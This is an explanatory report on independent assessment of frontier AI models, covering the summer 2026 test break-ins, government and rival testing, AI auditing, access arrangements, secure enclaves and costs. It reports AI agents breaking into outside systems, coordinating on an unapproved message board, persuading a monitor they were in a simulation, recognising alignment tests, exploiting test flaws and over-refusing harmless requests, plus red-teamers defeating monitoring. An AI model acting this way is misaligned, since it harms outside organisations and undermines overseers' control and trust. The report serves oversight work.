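Outside assessors also have no launch date to meet, which is most valuable when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers on both sides were quite uncertain about it. It isn't clear whether METR or Anthropic was right about the early warning threshold, but a board that heard only from its own staff might not have learned that there was a serious case for METR's view.

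Outsiders can also compare companies. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, a commentary by Freedman and Hadfield, points out that the public cannot know whether two developers judge the same risk in the same way. METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered four developers, is the best attempt at such a comparison so far. According to The Decoder, it documented dozens of incidents across all the major companies in which AI agents acted against their developers' intentions. A company that sees only its own incidents may take each one for a fluke. METR has since urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth.

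### The Boeing comparison

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, contrast AI with aviation. They write that if Boeing found a structural problem in an aircraft, it would not be the only one deciding whether the plane was fit to fly. The 737 MAX is a difficult case for this comparison, because Boeing had come fairly close to being the only one deciding.

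The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, it let Boeing do much of the certification work, including work on an automatic flight-control system that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. That system contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about how the system worked. Congress had already tightened the FAA's control over the employees who do this work.

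The Boeing case shows that a company under commercial pressure is a poor judge of its own product. It also shows how outside assurance can fail. The FAA had expert staff and the legal power to refuse approval, but it depended on Boeing for information about a system that Boeing had changed during development. An AI assessor who works from a developer's own scores and documents has the same weakness, and usually lacks the power to refuse approval.

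The comparison with Boeing fails in other ways. Aviation regulators can delegate certification because they have the authority to certify, while no US agency has to approve an AI model before release. Frontier developers are therefore even freer to judge themselves than Boeing was. Aircraft engineers also had long experience of what goes wrong when a critical system depends on a single sensor, so an independent expert with the full design had a fair chance of spotting the danger. Nobody has comparable experience of frontier models, and according to Anthropic, building tests that show how a model will behave in actual use is an open research problem, so an independent assessor with every document could still miss a fault.

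### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, three developers disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were trying to complete the tests, and in each case the developer or its contractor had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the model's full ability.

| Incident | Where the test ran | How it came to light |
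|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July | OpenAI's internal environment | Hugging Face reported an attack on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible |
| Claude models entered the systems of three organisations, from April onwards | An environment built by Irregular, an outside testing firm | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and reported on 30 July |
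| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems in January | A test built by the same firm | Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR |
| A Meta model breached another company | A test run that Irregular had misconfigured | Meta announced it on 5 August |
| Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet | UK AISI's own test, with internet access allowed | UK AISI reported it on 4 August |

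CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* includes Meta's statement, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers UK AISI's incident. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI models also got out during testing with Irregular. This seems separate from the Hugging Face attack, which began in OpenAI's own environment.

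Freedman and Hadfield argue that if OpenAI or Anthropic had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered what happened. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification, and both authors support a bill to license private verifiers. Their claim goes a little too far for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already told the police about the attack before it knew whose models were responsible, as Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. The public would have known about the attack but might never have learned whose models carried it out.

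The claim is much stronger for Anthropic. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months, according to the dates in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If Anthropic had not looked, the break-ins might well have remained unknown.

An outside assessor would not necessarily have found them. Anthropic was already working with an outside firm, Irregular, and neither company knew that the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic says both could have read the test records or network logs more carefully. Irregular's task was to measure how well a model could hack, and a firm with that task has no particular reason to search months of old records for harm to strangers.

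An assessor with continuing access to a developer's records, and the job of looking for misbehaviour, would have had a much better chance of catching the problem. OpenAI's agents began messaging each other through an internal software repository in May and caused an outage there in early July, so such an assessor would have had weeks to notice something odd. The January incident at Anthropic also suggests that outside scrutiny helps, because the company found it only when it had to prepare records for an outsider. But Anthropic made the finding itself, so it is weak evidence of what METR would have found alone.

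Outsiders clearly helped establish what happened in the Hugging Face incident. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents took part directly over six days, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. OpenAI published its own findings the same day in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so METR may not deserve all the credit for the larger number. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they mark. Readers can therefore check this investigation more easily than METR's later study of Anthropic.

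Anthropic's own account also changed. On 30 July, the company wrote that the incidents looked more like an operational failure than a fault in the models, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it attacked was part of a simulation. By 9 September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the models had been reckless. Anthropic attributed the earlier claim to its wish to disclose quickly. The correction is to its credit and shows that an in-house team can reject its own convenient first explanation, though it is impossible to say how far the expectation of METR's inquiry encouraged the correction.

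The incidents also count against outside testing in one respect, since every new test environment is another place a model could escape from. In its post-mortem, Irregular blamed "human oversight" (Johnson, 2026, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*). The firm also maintained that testers need to give models internet access to measure their hacking ability fully. Semafor reports that Irregular has nonetheless cut off access until it has a better way to contain the models. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told Semafor that keeping a model offline is a basic control. An internal auditor with ordinary security training could have checked that kind of control.

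### Government testing

Governments are the most established alternative to private assessors. They can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that private testers aren't allowed to hold, and they don't need the developer's fees. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to expand the federal government's role. It encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*. Private assessors have typically had only two to three weeks.

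The order requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' abilities. The National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, would then decide which models are advanced enough to count as "covered". Some operators of critical infrastructure would also get early access to prepare their defences. But participation is voluntary for developers, and the order forbids agencies to require a licence or prior approval for AI products. An earlier version asked for 90 days, but the White House dropped it after companies complained of overregulation.

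If the benchmarks are classified, a hospital choosing a model is unlikely to see the results. The order also centres on cybersecurity, so it does little to address other concerns, such as how a developer monitors its own agents. Staffing is also a problem. A federal programme launched in December 2025 to recruit technical talent had hired only ten people by late May. Brundage and colleagues favour a mix of commercial and nonprofit auditors, partly to avoid depending entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed.

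### Rivals and an industry body

Competing developers have the skills and computing power that many assessors lack. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, with some outer safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude refused up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, which kept its errors low but made it less useful. The tests covered only models already on sale, and neither company saw the other's internal practices.

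In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies let their rivals test their models before release, according to Rubio-Licht. A competitor has no wish to flatter a rival's model, but it has an interest in delaying the rival's launch or learning its secrets. Two companies that test each other's models may also both decide to be lenient. Customers would therefore have good reason to discount the results, whether favourable or not.

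An industry standards body would address some of these problems. It could set common tests, which no single assessor can do. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. By mid-September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment.

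A standards body's independence would depend on who ran it. Freedman and Hadfield want verifiers to sit outside developers' control and reject an industry-run body. FINRA can fine and expel brokers, and a government agency oversees it. An AI standards body without such powers would leave developers as free as they are now to release a model that had failed its tests. A body with those powers would probably still need assessors to do the testing, so private firms might work for it instead of disappearing.

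### Auditing by AI

AI systems can already do some of an assessor's reading. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million test records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, which no human team could have done in the few weeks available. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

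Anthropic's first search, in July, also used AI agents, and it missed a whole set of records, including those of the January incident. In later tests of Anthropic's monitors, new ones that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claim to be in a simulation persuaded the monitor too. An AI auditor can evidently be misled by the system it is auditing, and the risk may be greater when the two are closely related models.

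Automation also doesn't make in-house testing independent. When Anthropic uses Claude to check Claude, it is still a first-party check, however thorough. The same technique would be more convincing if an outsider used it. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting AI summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive for an assessor to see directly, which would address part of the argument for secrecy. The assessor would have to choose the model and the questions, and would need a way to confirm that the developer had handed over all the records.

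## What an assessment asks of the developer, step by step

An outside assessment takes time from the developer's staff as well as the assessor's. The security consultancy NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days, spread across ten consultants, assessing Private AI Compute, a Google cloud service that runs AI tasks. The technical work ran from April to September, and the public summary took 15 of the 100 person-days. The total excludes the time of Google's engineers, who had to supply source code and explain the design.

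### Scope and contract

An engagement starts when a developer wants a model tested before launch, or when an assessor proposes its own study. The developer's safety lead and product manager describe the model, its planned uses and the tests they have already run. The two sides then agree on the question to study, the model version to test and the dates. Talks can easily stall here because the developer won't describe an unannounced model until the assessor has signed a confidentiality agreement, and the assessor can't estimate the work without a description.

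The scope limits what the assessor can find. NCC Group's scope excluded the hardware-protected platform underneath the Google service, so its report provides no assurance about that layer. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that METR's agreement with OpenAI on the Hugging Face break-in excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, but readers have only OpenAI's account of what went wrong in training, and that is the information that matters most for OpenAI's next model.

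Lawyers on both sides then draft the contract. Charnock and colleagues want it to cover access rights, the handling of information, the assessor's independence and legal protections. They add that the parties may not foresee every kind of access the assessor will need, which is a good reason to include a quick way to grant more.

Publication rights are harder to agree on. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR structure and negotiate the agreements for its four-company pilot in early 2026. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so one that disliked its results could have left without readers knowing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses this term and acknowledges that the pilot's design did not provide robust accountability.

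Assessors have begun to set minimum terms of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent assessors, published the AEF-1 standard in 2025. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives its full title as *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, says it applies AEF-1 by requesting a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools and settings, and further versions without safety filters or safety training. It also says it chooses its own methods, controls the analysis and wording of its public reports, and discloses its funding and other conflicts of interest.

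AEF-1 binds the assessors who adopt it, not developers, so SecureBio can ask for access but can't insist on it. If SecureBio gets too little access to judge a risk, it says so in its public report. A developer that withholds access therefore risks public criticism or having the assessor decline the job.

### Vetting and accounts

Before opening any accounts for the assessor, the developer's security team wants to know that the assessor can keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how a small nonprofit does this. METR checks the backgrounds of new staff and trains them individually, with mock questioning. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows whose model it is. Only the researchers working on a model's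 evaluation can see its answers. METR has also passed a SOC 2 Type I examination of its security controls.

A new assessor may have none of this in place, and setting it up could take longer than the test. If the work involves classified information, the assessor's staff also need government clearance. The developer's engineers have to create accounts, raise usage limits and host model versions that nobody else is using, possibly while also preparing the launch.

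### What each kind of access allows

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI reported giving outside assessors of its o3 model both early checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) and the final launch candidates. Early access gives the developer time to fix problems, and the launch candidates are closer to what customers will use.

| Access | What the assessor can judge | What the developer risks |
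|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | How the product behaves under the tests | Little beyond what any customer could learn |
| Versions without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Theft or misuse of a more dangerous version; accidents during tests |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model suspected a test or planned to deceive | Rivals could learn from the reasoning or train on it |
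| Internal documents and interviews | Whether practice matches policy, and how staff reach decisions | Leaks of trade secrets, legal exposure, lost staff time |
| Training checkpoints and data | Whether bad behaviour appeared in training and then dropped out of sight | Exposure of training methods |
| Model weights | How the model works internally; any test, repeated at will | Loss of the entire model |

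Seeing a model's reasoning can change how an assessor interprets a good result. To test whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose, Apollo Research told it that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test. None of the comparison samples showed such signs. An assessor who saw only the answers would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

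An assessor with access inside the company can test systems that customers never see. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published the results in the autumn of 2026.

Apollo also wants outsiders to examine the training process, because a model might start scheming partway through and learn to hide it before the final version. According to MINT, Apollo proposes three tiers of access: checkpoints alone, then the training data and the model's responses during training, then records of how staff reacted to warning signs. The work could run alongside training, so it need not delay a release. Apollo hopes to do such assessments itself, but it has some evidence that they would be useful. For one experiment, it gave checkpoints from an o3 training run some extra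 training. In one test scenario, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one.

Developers rarely share model weights with assessors, though assessors with close ties to a developer may get access for work that requires it, such as studying a model's internal activity. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft EU rules would let official evaluators inspect weights and hosting infrastructure and have any access that the developer's employees have.

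### Secure rooms, enclaves and proofs

A developer can protect most secrets by having the assessor work on its premises. Charnock and colleagues list possible controls, such as company-managed devices, escorts, time-limited sessions, activity logs and a ban on taking copies away. These ordinary measures work today, but they require security staff, and the assessor may not be able to use its own tools. They could also let the developer see the assessor's notes. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over notes and records could undermine the assessor's independence.

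Assessors also need to keep their test questions secret, because questions that leak into training data are of little use for later tests. But if they send the questions through a developer's API, the developer's computers receive them in readable form. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that protects both sides' secrets. It uses a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even its operator can't read it. Most of the team works for Google or for OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software.

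The developer and the assessor each first request a signed fingerprint of the software running in the enclave and check that it matches the software they agreed on. The developer then uploads the model's weights and the code that runs the model, and the assessor uploads its questions and grading code. Either side may redact secret parts of its code, as long as those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. Once both sides have approved the test, the enclave runs it, sends the results to the agreed recipient and shuts down.

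In the summer of 2026, AVERI used this method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused questions from MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium. Singapore's AI Safety Institute did the same with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial in which Anthropic and UK AISI used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. The new pilot was the first to protect real secrets on both sides. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect the method to matter most for sensitive work, such as testing for cybersecurity or by government bodies.

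MINT describes several limits. Some of Google's code could not be inspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's own services signed and checked the enclave's fingerprint. This is a weakness because the method assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude against a user, and here the cloud provider also owned the model. The model fitted on a single chip, whereas the largest models need clusters. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing work, but legal agreements and code review took a lot of staff time. The enclave reduces the risk of leaks but doesn't make the engagement simpler to arrange.

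Researchers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting that covered them, among other subjects. A developer might one day use such a proof to show that its customers are getting the same model the assessor tested. The proofs can't show whether the test was a good one, and for large models they have so far taken too much computation for routine use.

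### Testing, and why tools and budgets change the result

During testing, the developer supplies computing power and someone to answer technical questions. Delays come from usage limits, accounts that stop working, and refusals by a model that was supposed to have no safeguards.

The result depends heavily on the "harness", the software around a model that provides its tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier parts of a long session, which kept important information available. The result also depends on how many tokens (small pieces of text) the model may process. When UK AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million in one simulated hacking exercise, performance rose by up to 59% and was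 still rising at the new limit, so the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost per success where testers can measure repeated attempts. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts needs about 50 tries on average, which a determined attacker might easily afford.

The right set-up depends on the claim being tested. OpenAI recommends using the strongest realistic harness and budget to find out what a model can do. To compare models, the assessor should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use the same harness or the same set of harnesses for every model. A test of safeguards should use the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could mount. For example, UK AISI's experts used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to build a harness that repeatedly applied one way around GPT-5.5's safeguards across a conversation. Testers who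 only typed prompts by hand might have judged the safeguards stronger than they were.

A high score can also overstate a model's ability. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI wants assessors to check for this in every assessment, along with refusals, faulty tasks, deliberate underperformance and answers the model had already seen. A two- or three-week window may not leave enough time for these checks.

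The advice in OpenAI's playbook is mostly sound, although OpenAI is a company that assessors test. OpenAI asks assessors to run at least a baseline in Codex, which makes sense for its own models because customers use Codex. It also warns, correctly, that too large a budget can make a problem look worse than it is, but the assessor should decide how large a budget a real attacker could have. The playbook does not settle how to test whether a model is misaligned, where the choice of harness may matter just as much.

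Tests with weakened safeguards also need their own safety rules. OpenAI (2026) describes the UK AISI incident of July 2026, in which models took unauthorised actions outside a hacking exercise. UK AISI had given the models internet access but had not told them what they could use it for. It detected the activity through monitoring on 28 July, three days after the test began, and contained it within about an hour. OpenAI heard about the incident on 3 August. In response, it undertook to review how it agrees on isolation, passwords and other credentials, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test, and notification. A contractual deadline for notifying OpenAI could have shortened the six-day gap.

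### From draft to published report

When the draft report arrives, the developer's researchers check the facts, and its lawyers and security staff look for confidential information. Each group may have to consult colleagues who know the details, so one disputed paragraph can delay the whole report.

Under SecureBio's rules, a developer may point out confidential business information but may not remove poor results or unfavourable findings. SecureBio withholds details that could help someone cause biological harm. If it redacts anything, it states whether the redactions affect its conclusions.

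METR's four-company pilot gave developers more control. They could redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR still regards this as better than earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some reports for approval. *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), URIBurner's summary of the pilot, places the evaluations and private reports between early March and early April, and the companies' approval of disclosures in April. If those dates are right, approving the disclosures took nearly as long as the evaluations and private reports.

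A published report should let readers see how far its findings apply. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to explain why they developed a test and which contexts the results apply to. OpenAI would also have evaluators report the exact version tested, along with the tools, safeguards and budget.

### Repair and retest

The developer's engineers need enough detail to reproduce a fault before they can fix it. But if the assessor shares its full test, the developer may end up training the model to pass that test without removing the underlying weakness. SecureBio therefore keeps a separate set of tasks that it never shares, reports overall scores instead of results on individual tasks, and forbids developers from training on its material. An assessor who wants to help with the fix could share a few examples of the fault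 and retest with new ones.

The retest should also include a sample of tasks unrelated to the fault, in case the repair made something else worse. The assessor's staff may have started work for another client by then, so the contract should reserve some of their time for the retest.

### When a finding expires

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that product updates can quickly make a finding out of date, and that the same question can produce a different answer after a change in settings or by chance. The figures in OpenAI's playbook suggest that new tools or a larger budget could overturn a finding even if the developer didn't change the model. A change outside the company could also overturn it, for instance if someone published a new way around the safeguards.

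Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, a report might conclude that a model can't reliably carry out a certain attack when it has no internet access, a named filter is on and it stays within a given budget. If the developer then gave the model internet access, readers would know not to rely on the finding anymore.

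The developer and the assessor need to agree in advance which events trigger a review, such as a new model version, a new tool, a weaker filter or a serious incident. The developer must keep version numbers for tools and filters as well as the model, and make somebody responsible for telling the assessor when one of these events occurs. Having a standing contract and keeping the assessor's accounts active saves weeks. The assessor also needs its earlier tests and results for comparison.

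Continuous checks require an automatic feed of changes to the product's settings, regular test questions, and people on both sides who respond to alerts. They work well for faults that people already know how to test for. Deeper reviews at set times can look for new problems, including in models the company never releases. METR ran exercises of this kind in February and March and again from August to October, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

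### A release calendar with a late change

Suppose a developer already has the contract and accounts in place and books three weeks of outside testing and a week for the report, a total of 20 working days, with release on day 21. These numbers are illustrative. On the morning of day 11, the developer replaces the model because the first version refused too many harmless programming requests.

| Working days | Original plan | After the change |
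|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Testing | Testing of the first version |
| 11–12 | Testing | Short set of tests on both versions; only the cybersecurity results differ |
| 13–15 | Last days of testing | Full cybersecurity tests on the new version, which reveal weaker refusals |
| 16–20 | Draft, corrections, redaction, final report | The five days of tests still outstanding; the developer repairs the refusals |
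| 21–22 | Release on day 21 | Retest of the repair, with the short set repeated |
| 23–27 | – | Draft, corrections, redaction, final report |
| 28 | – | Release |

The release slips by seven working days: two for the comparison, three for the repeated cybersecurity tests and two for the retest. Restarting the whole assessment on day 11 would have delayed the release by ten days, or twelve with the retest. The shorter route saves five days, but its short set of tests might miss a change in another area.

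The developer could still release on day 21, but with a repair that no outsider had tested. If it had included five spare days in the original calendar, the launch would have slipped by only two days. Freezing the model before testing would have avoided the extra comparison, but the developer would have had to launch a model that annoyed programmers or postpone the improvement to a later update.

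### Connecting a verification service to a live product

An application developer can have an outside service check its product while customers use it. In the most demanding arrangement, the service inspects every answer or action before it takes effect. The developer's engineers have to build and maintain the connection to the service. The figures below are again illustrative.

The service needs access to what it checks, which may include customers' questions, the product's answers, documents and an agent's planned actions. In a bank or hospital, much of this is confidential. The developer's privacy staff and lawyers have to settle where and for how long the service stores the data, and whether it may use the data for training. Removing names first reduces the risk, but it can also remove evidence the service needs, for example if it checks for leaks of personal details.

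Each check also adds delay. A pause of 0.3 seconds would hardly bother someone chatting with a product, but an agent that pauses at each of 40 steps takes 12 seconds longer. The developer might therefore check only steps that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions.

False alarms can be a bigger burden. Suppose a product handles 100,000 conversations a day, of which ten are harmful. The service catches nine of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, or about 1,000 a day. Fewer than one in a hundred alerts would be genuine, and if each took two minutes to review, staff would need more than 33 hours to get through a day's alerts. If the service blocked flagged conversations automatically instead, it would block about 1,000 harmless conversations a day.

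The developer must also decide whether the product keeps running when the service goes down. Letting it run means nobody checks it during the outage, while stopping it adds the service's downtime to the product's own. Two systems that each work 99.9% of the time, and fail independently, are both working about 99.8% of the time. Expected downtime in a 30-day month would rise from 43 minutes to 86.

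A developer that doesn't need to block harm as it happens can avoid most of this. The service can review a sample of records afterwards, or periodically send its own test questions, which don't require customer data. Neither method would stop a harmful payment, but either may be enough for a product that only drafts text for people to check.

Any of these arrangements leaves the developer somewhat dependent on its supplier. If the supplier updates its detection model, the number of alerts may jump even though the product hasn't changed. The contract should require notice of such updates. The developer should also keep its own records, so that it can check the service's verdicts and give a new supplier a baseline.

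## What outside assurance costs and when it is worth buying

A developer that brings in an assessor always gives up staff time and computing power, and may also have to pay a fee. It may launch later, repair faults it would otherwise have left alone, or be harmed by a leak or a damaging finding. Public figures exist for fees, staff time and computing power, though most are estimates or come from a single case. Hardly any exist for the effects of delays, repairs, leaks or damaging findings.

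### Fees

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that auditing a frontier developer would cost $300,000–600,000 at AAL-1, about $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels. Nobody can yet carry out a full audit at the highest levels, so the last figure is little more than a guess. The AAL-1 estimate looks about right when compared with NCC Group's review of Google's cloud service, which took 100 person-days. That would cost about €436,000 at the day rate that the certification company BSI has announced for examining AI systems.

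BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists prices for the outside assessments that the EU's AI Act requires for some high-risk systems. When BSI published it, the company was still waiting to be designated an official assessor, or "notified body". BSI would charge €6,535 to take on a company with up to ten sites. Assessing the company's quality management system, meaning its procedures for building, testing and monitoring products, would cost €2,390 a day. Examining the technical documentation, data and models would cost €4,356 a day for at least three days, and the annual fee starts at €2,720. Assuming the quality system takes five days to assess, a simple case would cost about €34,000 in the first year, or €29,000 with the 15% discount for small companies.

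Industry figures are much higher. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an advocacy piece in The Parliament Magazine, cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that put the yearly cost at €300,000, including more than €200,000 for certification. The association represents companies that would have to pay, and its figure may cover more complex products than the simple case above. There seems to be no official or scholarly figure for the cost of a SOC 2 examination or an AIUC-1 certificate, so a buyer has to collect quotes.

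Some assessments are free to the developer because METR takes no payment for them, but somebody still has to fund the assessor. Published budgets give only a rough idea of the cost. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff. That is about $930,000 per employee, but the article does not give the number of years the money would cover.

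### Staff time and computing

Bauer Group's *Effort Assessment & Go/No-Go*, one company's unfinished planning document for the AI Act, allows 400–800 staff hours or more for a high-risk system that needs an outside assessment and 268–536 hours for one the company may assess itself. At the document's implied rate of €120 an hour, the outside assessment adds roughly €16,000–32,000 in staff time, before the assessor's fee. On this one company's assumptions, much of the work is preparation that a careful company would do anyway, and only the extra hours count as a cost of outside assurance.

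No frontier developer seems to have published how much staff time it spends on assessors, but that time can grow beyond what was planned. When Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned two days at OpenAI and stayed for six, over three visits, because the first datasets were incomplete or unclear. OpenAI's staff had to answer questions and assemble new data during what the investigators call an unusually busy period.

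The best public figure for computing costs comes from the same investigation. The three investigators used about $400,000 of free API credits, partly because they needed AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Unless the work displaced paying customers, it probably cost OpenAI less than that, since API prices normally include a margin.

Simpler checks can be very cheap. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI system that looks for faults in a benchmark's tasks, and estimates that checking a 500-task benchmark with Claude Opus 4.7 costs $200–400. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower the cost of audits. It will do less to make interviews, contract talks and arguments over redactions cheaper.

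### Delay, repairs, leaks and damaging findings

No developer has published what a week's delay to a major model costs it. The cost depends on how many days the launch slips, which can be fewer than the assessment takes because outside testing can run alongside the developer's own. BSI charges more for a "dedicated" review, which makes the schedule more predictable. The listed price is €10,925 a day instead of €4,356, which adds nearly €20,000 to a three-day examination.

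There are also no public figures for the cost of repairs, even for OpenAI's week of work on GPT-6.2's refusals. If the company would have found and fixed a fault anyway, the assessor has affected only the timing of the repair cost.

The cost of a leak is known for one incident at an assessor. In March 2026, an attacker stole METR's key for public models and spent three weeks using up credits worth about $600,000. A researcher had put an AI-written app online with a flaw that silently switched off its login. METR noticed late, partly because its own tests use so much computing that heavy use looked normal. The model's developer had given METR the credits and so bore much of the loss. In May, a separate bug left some outputs from sensitive models exposed in principle, although METR believes the attackers never reached them. The theft of a training method or an unreleased model could cost far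 more, but nobody has published a figure for that.

A finding can also hurt the developer even if it never leaks. The law firm Cooley warns that an audit report may become a "roadmap" for regulators and serve as evidence in investigations or lawsuits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalties under Illinois's new law at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $500 million in revenue could easily pay either, so lawsuits and lost customers are likely to worry it more.

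Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions for the report. They stand by their conclusions. Still, if developers expect unfavorable findings to harm them seriously, assessors who depend on invitations have a reason to soften those findings.

### What governments have estimated

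European estimates of the AI Act's cost have varied mainly because people counted different things. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats the European Commission's original estimate that high-risk systems would cost at most €100–500 million a year across the EU for compliance, plus about €100 million for verification. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes an early dispute over these costs. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included the cost of setting up a quality management system, which can run to hundreds of thousands of euros. The Commission left it out because it assumed that most companies making AI already had one. That assumption is fair for a maker of medical devices but doubtful for a new software company.

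*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 to bring a system into compliance and up to 17% in added development costs. These estimates cover legal advice and engineering as well as any outside assessment, so they are a poor guide to an assessor's fee.

In November 2025, the Commission estimated that compliance and verification would cost 34% more, or €68–204 million a year, if the rules took effect before the technical standards were ready. The estimate came from a survey of companies that had signed a voluntary pact on the Act. The Commission appears to have counted the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would give an average of about 57%. Both figures reflect what companies expected, and few had gone through the process.

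American fiscal notes estimate costs to government, not to developers. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of enrolling AI auditors and handling complaints about them at $5–10 million a year, based on an early version of the bill. A later version, published by CalMatters, provides for a registry by January 2029. The committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), which covers an early version of a companion bill on private assessors, called the cost of designating them "unknown, potentially significant". The governor signed both bills in September 2026, according to CIO Dive.

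Illinois does not seem to have published a cost estimate for its audit requirement, and the Congressional Budget Office does not seem to have published one for the federal draft, the Great American AI Act. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the draft would give CAISI $100 million a year. That money would also fund research and model testing, so the cost of licensing private assessors is unclear.

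### A decision rule

A company that wants to know whether an assessment will pay for itself can compare two sums. It should buy if

added sales margin + expected losses avoided + lower premiums + saved customer reviews > fee + staff time + computing + delay + repairs + leaks and damaging findings.

Every term covers the same period, such as a year or the life of one model, and includes only what changes because the company buys the assessment.

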